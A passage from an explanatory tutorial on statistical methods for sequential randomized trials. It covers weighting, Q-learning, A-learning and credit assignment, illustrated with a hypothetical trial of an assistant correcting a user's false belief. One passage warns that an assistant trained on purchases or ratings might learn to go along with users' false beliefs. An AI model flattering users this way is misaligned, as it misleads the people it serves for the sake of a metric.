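- ask, then soften: 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.48

Asking is part of both the best policy and the worst one.

Simply counting the correct answers in all the conversations that fit ask-then-hold gives too high a success rate, because users who engaged are overrepresented. The second coin toss sent half of those who pushed back to a different policy, while everyone who engaged stayed in the count. The 280 conversations that fit include 160 users who engaged and 120 who pushed back and met an assistant that held its position. Engaged users therefore make up 57% of the count, although only 40% of users engage after the question. Of the 280 users, 192 were correct, which gives the inflated rate of 68.6%.

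Inverse probability weighting corrects the imbalance. A user who would engage after the question has a 1 in 2 chance of having a conversation that fits ask-then-hold, because only the first coin toss matters. Each such conversation therefore stands for two users and gets a weight of 2. For a user who would push back, both coin tosses have to match the policy, which has a probability of 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, so the weight is 4. Ghosh, Nahum-Shani and colleagues (2017) derive the same weights for a weight-loss trial with the same structure in *Non-Inferiority and Equivalence Tests in Sequential, Multiple Assignment, Randomized Trials (SMARTs)*.

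In general, if a conversation fits policy π, its weight is

W = 1 / [P(first action) × P(second action | history)],

and if it does not fit, W = 0. The second probability is 1 for users who engage, since the trial offers them only one option. To see why weighting works, take a user whose outcome under the policy would be Y(π), and let p be the probability that the trial gives this user the policy's actions. The weighted outcome is Y(π)/p with probability p and zero otherwise, so it averages p × Y(π)/p = Y(π). Averaging over users gives the value of the policy.

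The usual estimate divides the weighted sum of outcomes by the sum of the weights. For ask-then-hold, this is

(2 × 120 + 4 × 72) / (2 × 160 + 4 × 120) = 528 / 800 = 0.66.

The weighted estimate and the g-formula agree exactly here because the second coin toss split each group in half.

The standard error measures how much an estimate would typically vary if the researcher repeated the trial with new users. For the weighted estimate, it is approximately

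√[Σ W² (Y − 0.66)²] / Σ W = √592.9 / 800 = 0.030,

where Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The 120 conversations with a weight of 4 account for 79% of the sum under the square root. The value of a policy is thus hardest to pin down when it depends heavily on users who went through both coin tosses.

Dividing by a fixed 800 instead of the sum of the weights would raise the standard error to 0.045, because the estimate would then also vary with the number of users who happen to receive the policy's actions. Both versions are right on average. Ghosh and colleagues divide by the sum of the weights in their estimate, but their variance formula matches the fixed divisor.

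### Comparing two policies

Ask-then-hold does better than correct-then-soften by 0.66 − 0.56 = 0.10. The two policies start differently, so no conversation fits both, and the variances of their estimates add. The standard error of the difference is √(0.0304² + 0.0298²) = 0.043, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.02 to 0.18. The data favour ask-then-hold, but its advantage could be anywhere from trivial to large.

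This interval is valid only if the researcher chose the two policies before seeing the results. Four policies allow six comparisons, and picking the most striking one afterwards makes a false finding more likely. Murphy recommends naming in advance one main comparison between two simple policies with different openings.

Policies with the same opening share conversations. For example, the 160 users who engaged after the question count towards both ask-then-hold and ask-then-soften. If many of them happen to do well on the quiz, both estimates rise and the difference between the policies barely changes. That difference is 0.18, with a standard error of 0.039 and an interval of about 0.10 to 0.26. Wrongly treating the estimates as independent would give a standard error of 0.044.

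A SMART can also be seen as several ordinary randomized experiments joined together. *SMART Design & Analysis* (Montoya, Kosorok and colleagues, 2021) describes an HIV trial this way. The Great Wall trial contains three experiments: one compares openings among all users, one compares holding with softening among users who pushed back after a correction, and one makes the same comparison among users who pushed back after a question. Users decide for themselves whether to push back, so the trial contains no experiment on pushback and can't show what would have happened if all of them had pushed back.

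In the example, holding beats softening by 30 percentage points after a question, but softening leads by 10 points after a correction. The 10-point lead could easily be due to chance, since its 95% interval runs from about −4 to 24. If the reversal is real, the question may have shown the assistant what to address, or the two openings may lead different kinds of people to push back.

Murphy uses invented numbers to show that differences between people can be enough. Suppose half of the patients lead orderly lives and half lead chaotic ones. Non-responders with orderly lives go without drinking on 30% of days if their treatment is stepped up and 20% if it is switched. For those with chaotic lives, the figures are 10% and 15%. These figures don't depend on which treatment came first.

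Medication fails for 30% of patients in both groups, so its non-responders are an even mix, and stepping up works better for them on average than switching (20% against 17.5%). Therapy fails for 10% of patients with orderly lives and 50% of those with chaotic lives. Most of its non-responders are therefore in the chaotic group, and switching works better on average than stepping up (15.8% against 13.3%). The best second treatment depends on the first, even though the first doesn't change how any patient responds to the second.

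A SMART can estimate a policy's value without showing which explanation is right, because the people who push back after a question in the trial are the kind of people who would push back when the policy is in use.

### What an ordinary A/B test would find

Companies usually compare versions of a product with an A/B test, which assigns each user at random to one of two versions. The simplest way to develop a policy would be to run a separate test for each decision, first to choose the better opening and then to choose the better response to pushback.

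Suppose the assistant currently softens whenever a user pushes back. A test of openings would compare correct-then-soften (0.56) with ask-then-soften (0.48), and the developer would keep direct correction. The next test would compare correct-then-soften with correct-then-hold (0.52), and the developer would keep softening. Even with two large, well-run tests, the developer would settle on a policy that scores 0.56 and never try ask-then-hold, which scores 0.66. The same procedure would have found ask-then-hold if the assistant had already held its position, so the result depends on the starting policy.

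Running a SMART and comparing only the openings doesn't help either. Across both responses to pushback, 57% of users who were asked a question were correct, compared with 54% of those whom the assistant corrected. This 3-point difference is between mixtures of policies, and the probabilities used in the second randomization determine those mixtures. If the assistant had held its position with only a quarter of the users who pushed back, the expected results would have been 52.5% after a question and 55% after a correction, making correction the better opening. Murphy warns against this comparison for the same reason.

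The autism trial's main analysis was a comparison of this kind, because the children who began without the device followed two different policies. The comparison did little harm because both policies led to about 40 utterances.

An A/B test is the better choice when a developer already knows which two policies to compare. If all 800 users were split between ask-then-hold and correct-then-soften, the standard error of the difference would be 0.034, compared with 0.043 in the SMART. A SMART would need about 1,230 conversations to reach 0.034, because it also uses conversations to test the other two policies. Murphy sees SMARTs as a way to develop a policy, which researchers would then test against standard care in an ordinary two-group trial.

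### Would one random assignment at the start do as well?

The researcher could also compare the four policies without a second randomization, by assigning 200 users to each policy at the start and following that policy for the whole conversation.

Norwood, Davidian and Laber (2024), in *Adaptive Randomization Methods for Sequential Multiple Assignment Randomized Trials (SMARTs)*, note that the two procedures are equivalent when the odds are fixed in advance. In the example, about 80 of the 200 users assigned to ask-then-hold would engage and 120 would push back. The same would be true of the 200 assigned to ask-then-soften. Together, the two groups would contain about 160 users who engaged, 120 who pushed back and met an assistant that held its position, and 120 who pushed back and met one that softened, as in the SMART.

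The precision of the estimates depends on how the researcher analyses the data. An analysis that uses only a policy's own 200 users gives ask-then-hold a standard error of 0.0335. Also counting the 80 users who engaged under ask-then-soften lowers the standard error to 0.0304, which is equivalent to having about 21% more conversations. The gain is larger when comparing the two policies, where the standard error of the difference falls from 0.049 to 0.039, equivalent to 59% more conversations.

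Sharing helps most when few users push back, because the policies then differ in only a few conversations. It also helps more when there are many possible responses to pushback. If results vary equally within every group, sharing reduces the variance of a policy's estimated value by a proportion of

(share who engage) × (1 − 1 / number of responses to pushback).

With two responses, this is 20% if 40% of users engage and 45% if 90% engage. With ten responses, it is 81% if 90% of users engage.

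With assistants, there is another reason to delay the second randomization. A researcher who assigns policies at the start may put the whole policy into the model's instructions. A model told from the start to hold firm may ask its opening question more sharply than one told that it may soften. The users who engage under the two policies would then have had different conversations, and the researcher could no longer combine the two groups. Adding the second instruction only after the user pushes back ensures that the policies are identical up to that point.

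With this precaution, the trial's estimate may not apply to a released assistant that has the full instructions from the first message, because its openings may differ from those in the trial. The released assistant should therefore receive its instructions in the same way as the one in the trial.

The equivalence also fails if researchers change the odds of assignment during a trial to favour options that are doing well. Norwood and colleagues explain that a second assignment made later can then use newer results from other participants.

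### Fifteen policies for staying in HIV care

Sharing matters more in a trial with many policies. *Efficient and Robust Approaches for Analysis of SMARTs* (Montoya, Kosorok and colleagues, 2022) describes ADAPT-R, which enrolled 1,809 people starting HIV treatment in Kenya and tested ways to keep them coming to the clinic. Researchers randomly assigned each person to text messages, transport vouchers for attending on time, or the usual education and counselling.

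People who were more than 14 days late for a visit during the first year were counted as having a lapse in care and were randomly assigned a second time, to text messages with vouchers, a peer who helped them return to care, or standard outreach. People who had no lapse and were getting messages or vouchers were randomly assigned to continue or stop. The outcome was being alive with the virus suppressed after two years.

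This design has 15 embedded policies. If the researchers had divided the participants equally among them and analysed each group separately, each policy would have had about 120 people. Instead, between about 200 and 300 participants fit the policy of sending text messages, then continuing them for people without a lapse and providing a peer for those with one. They include one in six of the people without a lapse and one in nine of those with one.

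Plain weighting still ignores most of what researchers know about each person. Montoya and colleagues therefore compared it with methods that also use characteristics such as age, clinic and immune cell count to predict the outcome. Murphy's 2005 paper includes an estimator that shows the idea. With a prediction added for each user before the conversation starts, it becomes the average over all users of

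m₁ + W₁ (m₂ − m₁) + W₁W₂ (Y − m₂).

Here m₁ is the user's predicted quiz result under the policy before the conversation starts, and m₂ is the updated prediction after the user has reacted to the opening. W₁ and W₂ are the weights for the two assignments, and each is zero if the assistant did not follow the policy at that point. The estimate starts with a prediction for every user, then corrects the errors using data from the users who received the policy's actions.

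The estimate varies less when the predictions are good, because only small errors remain to be corrected. Even bad predictions do not bias the estimate in a large trial, because the researcher knows the odds of every assignment and the weighted corrections cancel the errors on average. An estimate that relied on the predictions alone would not have these corrections. In simulations by Montoya and colleagues, such an estimate was usually the most biased, by as much as 1.4 percentage points.

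The ADAPT-R analysis used a related method, targeted maximum likelihood estimation. It makes the predictions with machine learning, adjusts them until their weighted errors average zero, and then averages the adjusted predictions. In simulations based on the trial's participants, the best weighting method had 1.36 to 1.58 times the variance of this method, so it would need 36% to 58% more participants to be as precise.

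The choice of method changed the trial's conclusions. With targeted estimation, starting with messages or vouchers and then providing a peer after a lapse led to better viral suppression than standard care throughout. None of the weighting methods showed a statistically significant difference, and their confidence intervals were about twice as wide. Part of that gap arose because some of the weighting intervals were wider than necessary. In the simulations, they contained the true value more than 99% of the time instead of the intended 95%.

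A much simpler improvement is to weight by the observed proportions. Suppose the coin toss after the question had assigned 130 users to an assistant that held and 110 to one that softened. The weight for the first group would be 2 × 240/130 = 3.7 instead of 4. This restores the proper share of the total for users who push back. In both of Montoya and colleagues' simulations, weighting by the known odds gave at least twice the variance of weighting by the observed proportions.

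Dawson and Lavori (2012), in *Efficient design and inference for multistage randomized trials of individualized treatment policies*, observe that data from multistage trials, unlike records of ordinary care, often need no statistical model to smooth them. In the Great Wall trial, for example, each of the six groups is large enough to summarize with a simple percentage.

In a trial of assistants, useful predictors would include how sure users were of the belief beforehand and how well they did on an earlier quiz. The researcher should choose the prediction method before looking at the outcomes, because choosing it afterward gives them another way to search for a result they like. Montoya and colleagues chose their method by testing candidate methods on the real participants' characteristics combined with simulated outcomes.

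### What to randomize in an assistant

As of December 2026, no published SMART appears to have compared the policies of a general-purpose assistant. Other SMARTs have included automated messages in the treatment, including the texts in ADAPT-R and an app with supportive texts in the weight-loss trial. But a scheduled text is much easier to define than a reply that a language model composes for one user.

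The researcher could randomize the assistant's instructions. When a user pushes back, software adds a hidden note telling the model either to keep its position and give evidence or to acknowledge that the user may have a point. This resembles how developers shape assistants, but the model may not follow the note. Therapists in the autism trial might also not follow their protocol, so Kasari and colleagues rated 20% of the sessions and found that therapists followed it about 94% of the time.

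A trial of assistants could check a sample of replies in the same way. Its main analysis should still keep every user in the group they were randomly assigned to, even if the model did not follow its instructions. Dropping conversations in which the model failed to hold its position would mostly remove those with the most persistent users. Keeping them means the trial estimates the value of instructing the model to hold its position, which is what a developer can put into practice.

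Another approach is to randomize the reply. The model drafts one reply that holds its position and one that softens it, and software picks one at random to send. A reviewer can check both drafts beforehand and make them similar in length and warmth, which makes it easier to tell why one works better. This takes more time and computation, and the matched replies may not resemble what the assistant would normally write.

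The researcher could also have a different model take over after pushback. That would help a developer decide whether to send difficult conversations to a more expensive model. It would reveal little about whether holding or softening works better, because two models differ in many ways.

Whatever the trial randomizes, each policy must specify what the assistant does for the rest of the conversation. For example, a policy could have the assistant keep following its second instruction until the end, even if the user pushes back again. The trial also needs a rule for when to check for pushback. In the weight-loss trial, researchers checked progress at weeks 2, 4 and 8, and randomly assigned participants a second time as soon as their average loss fell below half a pound a week. Software could similarly check each of the user's first three messages after the opening one.

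Pushback needs a precise definition. A user who replies "I read it in a schoolbook" is probably objecting if the assistant has just corrected them directly, but may just be answering the question if the assistant has asked what the belief is based on. The rule must cover how to classify such replies and what to do with users who change the subject or leave.

The researcher has to fix the rule for what counts as pushback before the trial because it determines which users are randomized a second time. The rule is also part of every embedded policy, since the meaning of "hold if the user pushes back" depends on it. If a language model classifies the replies, the researcher must keep the same version and instructions throughout. Even if the classifier sometimes mistakes an answer for an objection, the trial still correctly estimates the value of a policy that uses that classifier. The estimate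 would not carry over to an assistant that uses a different one.

Changing the definition after seeing the quiz results can distort the estimate much more. Of the 120 users whose assistant held its position after a question, 48 were wrong on the quiz. Suppose an analyst rereads those conversations, decides that 20 of the 48 had not really pushed back, and removes them. The estimated value of ask-then-hold rises from 0.66 to 528/720 = 0.73, even though the assistant and its users have not changed.

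The researcher can use a simple, fixed rule and still keep the full transcripts. These can later help the researcher find a policy better than any of the four, such as one where the assistant holds its position only with users who give no source for their belief.

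## How does Q-learning find the best policy from trial data?

With four policies, a researcher can estimate the value of each and pick the highest. Longer conversations allow too many policies for this. Five decision points, with two actions at each and two possible user reactions in between, already give about two billion. Q-learning finds the best policy without comparing them all. It starts at the last decision and works backwards, choosing the best action for each possible history, of which there are only 341 in this case.

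### Starting at the end

A Q-function gives the expected final outcome of taking an action after a given history and acting in the best way afterwards. The Q stands for quality. At the last decision point there is no "afterwards", so with two decision points the later Q-function is just the average outcome among users with the same history h₂ and the same action a₂:

Q₂(h₂, a₂) = E[Y | h₂, a₂].

The best action is the one with the highest Q₂, and its expected outcome is the value of having reached that history:

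V₂(h₂) = max Q₂(h₂, a₂), taken over the available actions.

The Q-function for the opening averages these values over the histories that the opening leads to:

Q₁(h₁, a₁) = E[V₂(H₂) | h₁, a₁],

where h₁ is what the researcher knows before the opening. Schulte, Tsiatis and colleagues (2012), in *Q- and A-Learning Methods for Estimating Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, extend these definitions to any number of decision points. They prove that always taking the action with the highest Q gives the policy with the highest value, as long as consistency, sequential ignorability and overlap hold.

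In practice, a researcher fits one regression per decision point, in reverse order. Laber, Lizotte and colleagues (2010), in *Dynamic treatment regimes*, set out the steps for two decisions:

1. Fit a regression that predicts the final outcome from the history and the second action.
2. Replace each person's outcome with the prediction for the best second action.
3. Fit a regression that predicts this new outcome from the opening and what was known before it.

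Murphy studied this use of Q-functions in 2005, and in 2012 Nahum-Shani and colleagues presented it as an extension of ordinary regression to several stages. Laber and colleagues think the approach appeals to statisticians because much of what they know about regression carries over.

In the Great Wall trial, the regression for the second action is only a table of averages:

| History | Q₂ if the assistant holds | Q₂ if it softens | Best action | V₂ |
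|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction, then pushback | 0.25 | 0.35 | Soften | 0.35 |
| Question, then pushback | 0.60 | 0.30 | Hold | 0.60 |

Users who engaged had only one possible continuation, so their values are the averages of 0.70 after a correction and 0.75 after a question. The researcher now gives all 160 users who pushed back after a correction an outcome of 0.35, including the 80 whose assistant held its position. All 240 who pushed back after a question get 0.60. Averaging over everyone who had the same opening gives

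- Q₁(correct) = 0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.56
- Q₁(ask) = 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.60 = 0.66

The best policy is to ask, then hold if the user pushes back. With so few groups, Q-learning gives the same answer as listing the four policies.

A researcher who chose the opening with the higher immediate engagement (60% against 40%) would wrongly pick direct correction. The protocol *Developing adaptive interventions for adolescent substance use treatment settings* cites avoiding such short-sighted choices as a reason to use Q-learning.

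The SMART protocol *Adaptive Antiretroviral Therapy Adherence Interventions for Youth Living With HIV* warns that a single regression with the opening, the user's reaction and the follow-up all as predictors can be biased, even when every treatment is randomized. This is because it adjusts for the user's reaction, which the opening itself affects. In the Great Wall data, asking beats correcting by 5 points among users who engaged (75% against 70%) and by 15 points among users who pushed back (45% against 30%), but by only 3 points overall.

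The rule for the second action can be useful on its own, for example when one assistant takes over a conversation from another. Schulte and colleagues show that the rule still gives the best action for someone who arrives midway if the recorded history contains everything that influenced both the earlier treatment and the later outcome. The rule could recommend the wrong action if the first assistant asked questions only of users who seemed open-minded and the history did not record that they seemed so.

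### The online algorithm of the same name

Computer scientists use "Q-learning" for an algorithm that Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989. It learns while acting. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in state s′, the program updates its estimate:

new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − old Q(s, a)].

The step size α controls how much each experience changes the estimate, and γ controls how much later rewards count. The program sometimes takes an action that looks worse, to find out whether it is better than it seems.

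In *DialogXpert*, Rakib, Mehrish and colleagues (2025) trained a dialogue system this way. At each turn, a language model proposes four actions from a predefined list, a small network estimates their Q-values, and another language model writes the reply. During training, language models also play the user and award the rewards. The network keeps updating as new conversations come in.

Both versions of Q-learning take a maximum over later actions. But a researcher with trial data has a fixed set of conversations and can't try an action again to check whether a good result was luck, so they have to work out how uncertain the estimated policy is. Laber and colleagues found many computer science algorithms for estimating good policies but, to their knowledge, no confidence intervals or tests for the results.

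### Why the larger estimate is usually too high

Suppose that holding and softening after a correction each lead 30% of users to the right answer. With 80 conversations each, the observed rates will differ by chance, and Q-learning will use the higher one. In the example, the observed rates were 25% and 35%, so Q-learning would enter 0.35 when the true value is 0.30.

The larger of two numbers equals their average plus half the distance between them. The average of the two estimates is right on average, but the distance is never negative, so the larger estimate is too high on average. Laber and colleagues use this decomposition to explain the bias. Here the standard error of each rate is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 80) = 0.051, and that of the difference is 0.072. If the estimates are roughly normal, the average excess is

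0.072 / √(2π) ≈ 0.029.

Since 40% of users push back after a correction, this inflates Q₁(correct) by 0.4 × 0.029, or about 0.012. That is small compared with the 0.10 gap between the openings, but it could change which opening looks better if the gap were smaller.

The bias is greatest when the follow-ups are equally good. If softening really were 10 points better than holding after a correction, the average excess would be only about 0.003, because the worse action would rarely score higher in the trial. After a question, where holding leads by 30 points, the excess would be practically zero. The bias therefore favours openings whose follow-ups are hard to tell apart.

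It also grows with the number of options. If the researcher divided the same 160 users among ten equally good replies, 16 to each, the estimated value of the best-looking reply would exceed its true value by about 0.18 on average. This would inflate the estimated value of the opening by about 0.07.

### Why ordinary confidence intervals fail

An ordinary 95% interval extends about two standard errors to either side of an estimate, which works if the estimate varies symmetrically around the truth. When two options are equally good, the larger of their estimated values does not vary symmetrically around their true value.

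With two such options, an ordinary interval around the larger estimate still contains the truth in about 95% of trials, but when it misses, it is almost always too high. It lies entirely above the truth in about 5% of trials and entirely below it in fewer than one in a thousand. With ten options, it contains the truth in only about 78% of trials.

The researcher can't subtract the bias because its size depends on the true difference between the options, which is unknown. Laber and colleagues examined a method that pulls the larger estimate towards the average of the two when they are close. Its recommended setting reduces the bias about thirteenfold in large samples if the true difference is exactly zero. But if the options differ slightly, the method can add more bias than it removes. In the worst of their simulations, its 95% intervals for the average first-stage outcome contained the true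 value only 62% of the time.

The standard bootstrap also has trouble. It draws many new samples of the same size from the data, with replacement, and recalculates the estimate for each one. This treats the observed gap between the options as the true gap. If the options are really tied but the data show a 10-point gap, the bootstrap simulates trials in which the true gap is 10 points.

Laber and colleagues tested 95% intervals for the effect of the first treatment in nine simulated trials with 150 participants each. When the second stage had two options, standard bootstrap intervals contained the true effect between 92.5% and 93.9% of the time. With three options, coverage fell as low as 88.5%.

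An m-out-of-n bootstrap draws samples smaller than the original. This makes random variation larger relative to the observed gap between the options, so the option that ranks higher changes more often from sample to sample, and the samples better reflect a possible tie. In the simulations with two options, a version that chose the sample size from the data achieved coverage between 94.5% and 96.6%.

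Laber and colleagues' method, the adaptive confidence interval, first separates people for whom the second treatment clearly matters from those for whom it may not. For the latter group, it calculates upper and lower limits on the estimate's error across all possible true effect sizes, then bootstraps those limits. With two treatment options, intervals from the version tuned to the data contained the true value 94.3% to 97.1% of the time and were 5% to 15% wider than standard bootstrap intervals. An older approach by Robins calculates an interval for every plausible effect of the second treatment and combines them. This is safe, but the resulting intervals were up to twice as wide as the adaptive ones.

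A new trial avoids the problem. The researcher fixes the policy that looked best, such as ask-then-hold, and compares it with the current policy among new users. The researcher did not use the new results to choose the policy, so an ordinary confidence interval is valid. If recruiting new users is too expensive, the researcher can choose the policy with half of the original conversations and estimate its value with the other half. In the Great Wall example, splitting the conversations would raise the standard error for ask-then-hold from 0.030 to 0.043.

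A developer about to release an assistant usually needs to know the value of the chosen policy, which a fresh trial estimates. The special intervals concern what the best policy would achieve.

### When the regression is wrong

A table of averages no longer works when the history has many details, such as how sure the user was at the start, how well they did on an earlier quiz and whether they named a source. The researcher must then choose which details to use and how to model their relationship to the outcome.

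Laber and colleagues give the example of a SMART for children with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Its plan called for more than 360 measurements per child over eight months. For the second decision, they reduced these to a handful, including initial symptom severity, whether the child had followed the first treatment, and the month in which that treatment was judged to have failed.

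A detail can change the recommended action only if it changes the difference between the actions' outcomes. An earlier quiz score might predict the later score well but be useless for choosing an action, because users who did well before might do well again whether the assistant holds or softens. Whether a user has named a source might predict the later score poorly but still determine which action is better.

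A common model for two actions, coded a = 1 for holding and a = 0 for softening, is

Q₂(h, a) = m(h) + a × C(h),

where m(h) is the expected outcome after softening and C(h) is how much better holding is. Researchers often make both of them linear, so that each detail adds a fixed amount per unit.

A linear model is usually wrong for the opening, even if one is exactly right for the second decision. Suppose softening always leads to 0.30, while holding leads to 0.30 + 0.1x, where x measures how open the user is to evidence and can be negative. The best action then gives 0.30 when x is negative and 0.30 + 0.1x when x is positive, which no straight line can match. Averaging over the values of x that may follow an opening smooths out the corner at x = 0 but still leaves a curve. Schulte and colleagues derive this curve for normally distributed x and conclude that a linear model would probably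 approximate it poorly.

One repair, called interactive Q-learning, postpones taking the maximum. Wang and Tom explain that the researcher separately models m and the distribution of C given the opening, then calculates the average gain from holding only when C is positive. Another option is to replace linear regression with machine learning. Schulte and colleagues warn that doctors may not trust the resulting "black box" rules, and suggest fitting a simple decision tree to the predictions to see what drives them.

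Kojima (2026) says in *Feedback-Aware Tuning of Recursive Q-Learning* that checking each regression separately isn't enough. Choosing a different model for the later decision changes the outcomes the researcher uses to fit the earlier regression, and can change which earlier model appears to fit best. Kojima therefore compares complete backward fits by how accurately they predict the Q-function at a chosen stage. This doesn't guarantee the best policy, because a model can predict outcomes well overall and still rank two similar actions wrongly.

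### A-learning

Choosing between two actions requires only C(h), the difference between them. Advantage learning, or A-learning, models this difference and doesn't need a correct model of the rest of the outcome.

For users with the same history, a simple version finds the C that satisfies

Σ (A − π) × (Y − A × C − θ) = 0.

A is 1 if the assistant held and 0 if it softened, π is the probability of holding, and θ is any guess at the average outcome after softening. For the 240 users who pushed back after a question, π is 1/2. Of the 120 whose assistant held, 72 were correct, and of the 120 whose assistant softened, 36 were. The equation becomes

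½ × (72 − 120C − 120θ) − ½ × (36 − 120θ) = 0,

so C = 36/120 = 0.30. The guess θ cancels out, however bad it was. In other trials the groups may not be exactly equal, but errors in θ still cancel on average, because the coin toss is unrelated to anything that came before it. After a correction, the same calculation gives C = −0.10.

A-learning also works backwards, but it uses each user's actual outcome if they received the better action and adds the estimated loss if they received the worse one. Of the 120 users who pushed back after a question and met an assistant that softened, 36 were correct. Adding the estimated loss of 0.30 for each of them gives a total of 72, the same as for those whose assistant held. With the 120 correct answers from engaged users, the average for asking is (120 + 72 + 72) / 400 = 0.66, as before.

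A researcher who doesn't know the odds of each action, as when the data come from ordinary care, has to estimate them with a model. Schulte and colleagues show that A-learning still approaches the right answer in large samples if the model for C is correct and either the model for the odds or the one for m is correct. Q-learning has this guarantee only if the models for both C and m are correct.

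This protection makes A-learning less precise than Q-learning when all the models are correct. In simulations by Schulte and colleagues with 200 patients, one decision and correct models, A-learning would have needed about 2.7 times as much data to match Q-learning's precision in estimating how the treatment effect varied with a patient characteristic. Yet the policies from Q-learning and A-learning were almost equally good, achieving 97% and 95% of the best possible value. When Q-learning's model was badly wrong, its policies achieved about 10% less value than A-learning's.

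In those simulations, the probability of treatment depended on the patient. When there is only one decision and a coin toss assigns the treatment, Q-learning and A-learning give identical answers for some common linear models. A-learning is therefore less useful in a simple trial than in records where users' traits affected what they received. A-learning also doesn't remove the bias from maximization, because it still involves choosing the better action for each user.

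### When the action is a piece of writing

Holding and softening are labels that each cover many possible replies. If the action is the exact text, each reply may occur only once in the data, so there would be no repeated outcomes to average.

*Policy Learning with a Natural Language Action Space* (Zhang, Wang and Dhillon, 2025) replaces the table of averages with a text classifier. A language model turns each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents it. The classifier, which serves as the Q-function, estimates the probability of a good outcome from the embeddings of the history and the action.

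To find a better action, the program uses gradient ascent, making several small changes to the numbers in the action's embedding, each in the direction that raises this probability. The researchers also trained a model to reproduce any text they gave it, and its second half, the decoder, turns the altered embeddings back into words. Of the embeddings that raised the probability, the program keeps the one whose text another language model rates as most fluent. The classifier's estimate for the improved text then becomes the outcome for the previous stage.

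In one test, the method changed "Avoid reaching out for social support" to "Consider reaching out for social support". The task came from a study of medical interns' mental health. The interns' answers to a depression questionnaire were real, but the study's advice messages were not public, so Zhang and colleagues had ChatGPT write substitutes, half meant to be effective and half useless or harmful. They combined these at random into two-stage sequences and used the number of effective messages in each sequence as its outcome. Other tests involved rewriting hate speech and negative Yelp reviews.

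The best version turned 57.3% of the ineffective messages into ones that a separate classifier judged effective, compared with about 23% for two existing text-rewriting methods. Three graduate students also rated 50 examples from the Yelp reviews and judged 45.3% of the new method's rewrites successful, compared with 41% and 26% for the two existing methods and 78% for rewrites by people.

No live user read or responded to the messages. The backward step also added little because of how the sequences were built. The outcome was the number of effective messages, so an effective second message added one to the count whatever came before it. The best second action therefore never depended on the first, and an opening could not have a delayed benefit like that of the question in the Great Wall example. The results show that the method can search for text that a classifier rates highly, but don't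 establish that it can find a good policy for talking with people.

Searching through all possible text also worsens the bias from maximization. Gradient ascent can find replies that the classifier wrongly scores highly, particularly if they are unlike anything in its training data.

### Q-functions for training assistants

In *Iterative Policy Optimization*, Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2025) pair each assistant reply in recorded conversations with the result of the whole conversation, such as whether it solved the user's problem. They then train a model to predict this result from the history and the reply. This prediction estimates Q^π, the expected outcome of giving the reply and then continuing with the current policy π. The method therefore needs no maximum over later replies, whereas the Q-functions of treatment trials assume the best possible continuation.

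The developer then trains the assistant on single replies. A standard method is to have the assistant write several replies to the same history, score each with Q^π, and make the higher-scoring ones more likely. The developer doesn't have to simulate the rest of the conversation, because Q^π estimates how it would turn out. The developer then releases the improved assistant, collects new conversations and repeats the process.

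Jiang and colleagues prove that if the new policy's replies have at least as high an average Q^π as the old policy's after every history, then the new policy's value is at least as high. This holds because using the new policy for one reply and the old one afterwards can't lower the value. The same is then true for two replies, and so on to the end of the conversation. The guarantee weakens when Q^π is estimated from data, because any such estimate contains errors.

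Suppose an assistant uses both openings but almost always softens after pushback. Its Q^π is about 0.56 for correcting and 0.48 for asking, so training makes it choose correction more often. Training on the rare conversations in which it asked and then held its position also makes it hold its position more often after asking. In the next round, the value of asking rises to nearly 0.66, and the assistant can switch to it, but it can only learn this new value if it still asks occasionally. An assistant that had stopped asking would be stuck with direct correction, like the developer who ran separate A/B tests.

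Jiang and colleagues recognize that if an assistant nearly always gives the same reply to a history, Q^π is reliable only for that reply. They suggest instructing the model to randomly vary features of its replies, such as tone and length, during data collection. They also avoid seeking the best continuation in a single round, because repeated improvement on the same data could quickly lead to replies that the data don't cover.

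In tests on six kinds of negotiation, the method did better than other training methods over several rounds. Both negotiators were language models, so the tests don't show how well the method would work with people.

The choice of outcome matters as much as the method. Jiang and colleagues mention purchases as one possible outcome. An assistant trained to maximize purchases, or users' ratings at the end of a chat, might learn to go along with a user's false belief if doing so raised purchases or ratings. A Q-function fitted to scores on the later quiz would assign a higher value to going along with the belief only if it helped users learn.

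### Labelled reply types

A researcher can avoid many of these difficulties by studying a few labelled types of reply. In the Great Wall trial, 160 users pushed back after a correction. Two types of reply would give 80 conversations each, enough for a rough comparison. If every user received a different reply, each reply would be tested in only one conversation, and any that succeeded would have a success rate of 100%. Using a few types also makes it easy to ensure that each occurs often enough, and it leads to rules that people can read and criticize.

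DialogXpert uses labels on a larger scale, with predefined lists of actions for tasks such as negotiation, emotional support and tutoring. Rakib and colleagues report success rates above 94% in all three, in conversations with simulated users that averaged fewer than three turns. The network only ranks a few candidate actions, and the language model writes the replies.

But the estimated value of a label depends on which model writes the replies. "Hold" might lead to 60% correct answers with one model and 45% with its successor, because the successor's replies sound more impatient. A trial that compares only labels also can't show which wording of each type of reply works best, or evaluate a type that it left out. If the best response to pushback is to ask the user to help check the schoolbook's claim, a trial that tests only holding and softening won't find it.

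## How can credit be given to a single turn?

A trial can establish that users learn most under ask-then-hold without showing how much each of the two replies contributed. Developers often want to know each reply's contribution because they repair and train assistants one reply at a time. But the effect of a reply depends on what else is allowed to change after it, and studies of single turns differ in what they allow.

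### Three effects of the same reply

Suppose a researcher wants to know what the assistant gains in the Great Wall scenario by opening with a question instead of a correction.

One approach keeps the user's later messages fixed. The researcher takes a recorded conversation, replaces the opening and has the assistant answer the user's next message again. This can show how the opening affects the assistant's behaviour, such as whether it is less likely to soften after stating a correction outright, but not how the opening affects quiz results, because the user who took the quiz never read the new opening.

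Another way to assign credit is to change the assistant's opening, let the user react to it, and keep the assistant's rule for later turns the same. If that rule is to soften after pushback, the policy's value is 0.56 when the assistant opens with a correction and 0.48 when it opens with a question. Asking instead of correcting then gets a credit of −8 percentage points, which includes its effect on how many users push back.

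The researcher can also change what the assistant does afterwards. If it holds its position after pushback, the value rises from 0.52 with a correction to 0.66 with a question, and asking gets a credit of +14 points. In general, if the assistant holds with a share q of the users who push back,

credit for asking = (0.48 + 0.18q) − (0.56 − 0.04q) = −0.08 + 0.22q.

Asking is the better opening only if q is above about 0.36.

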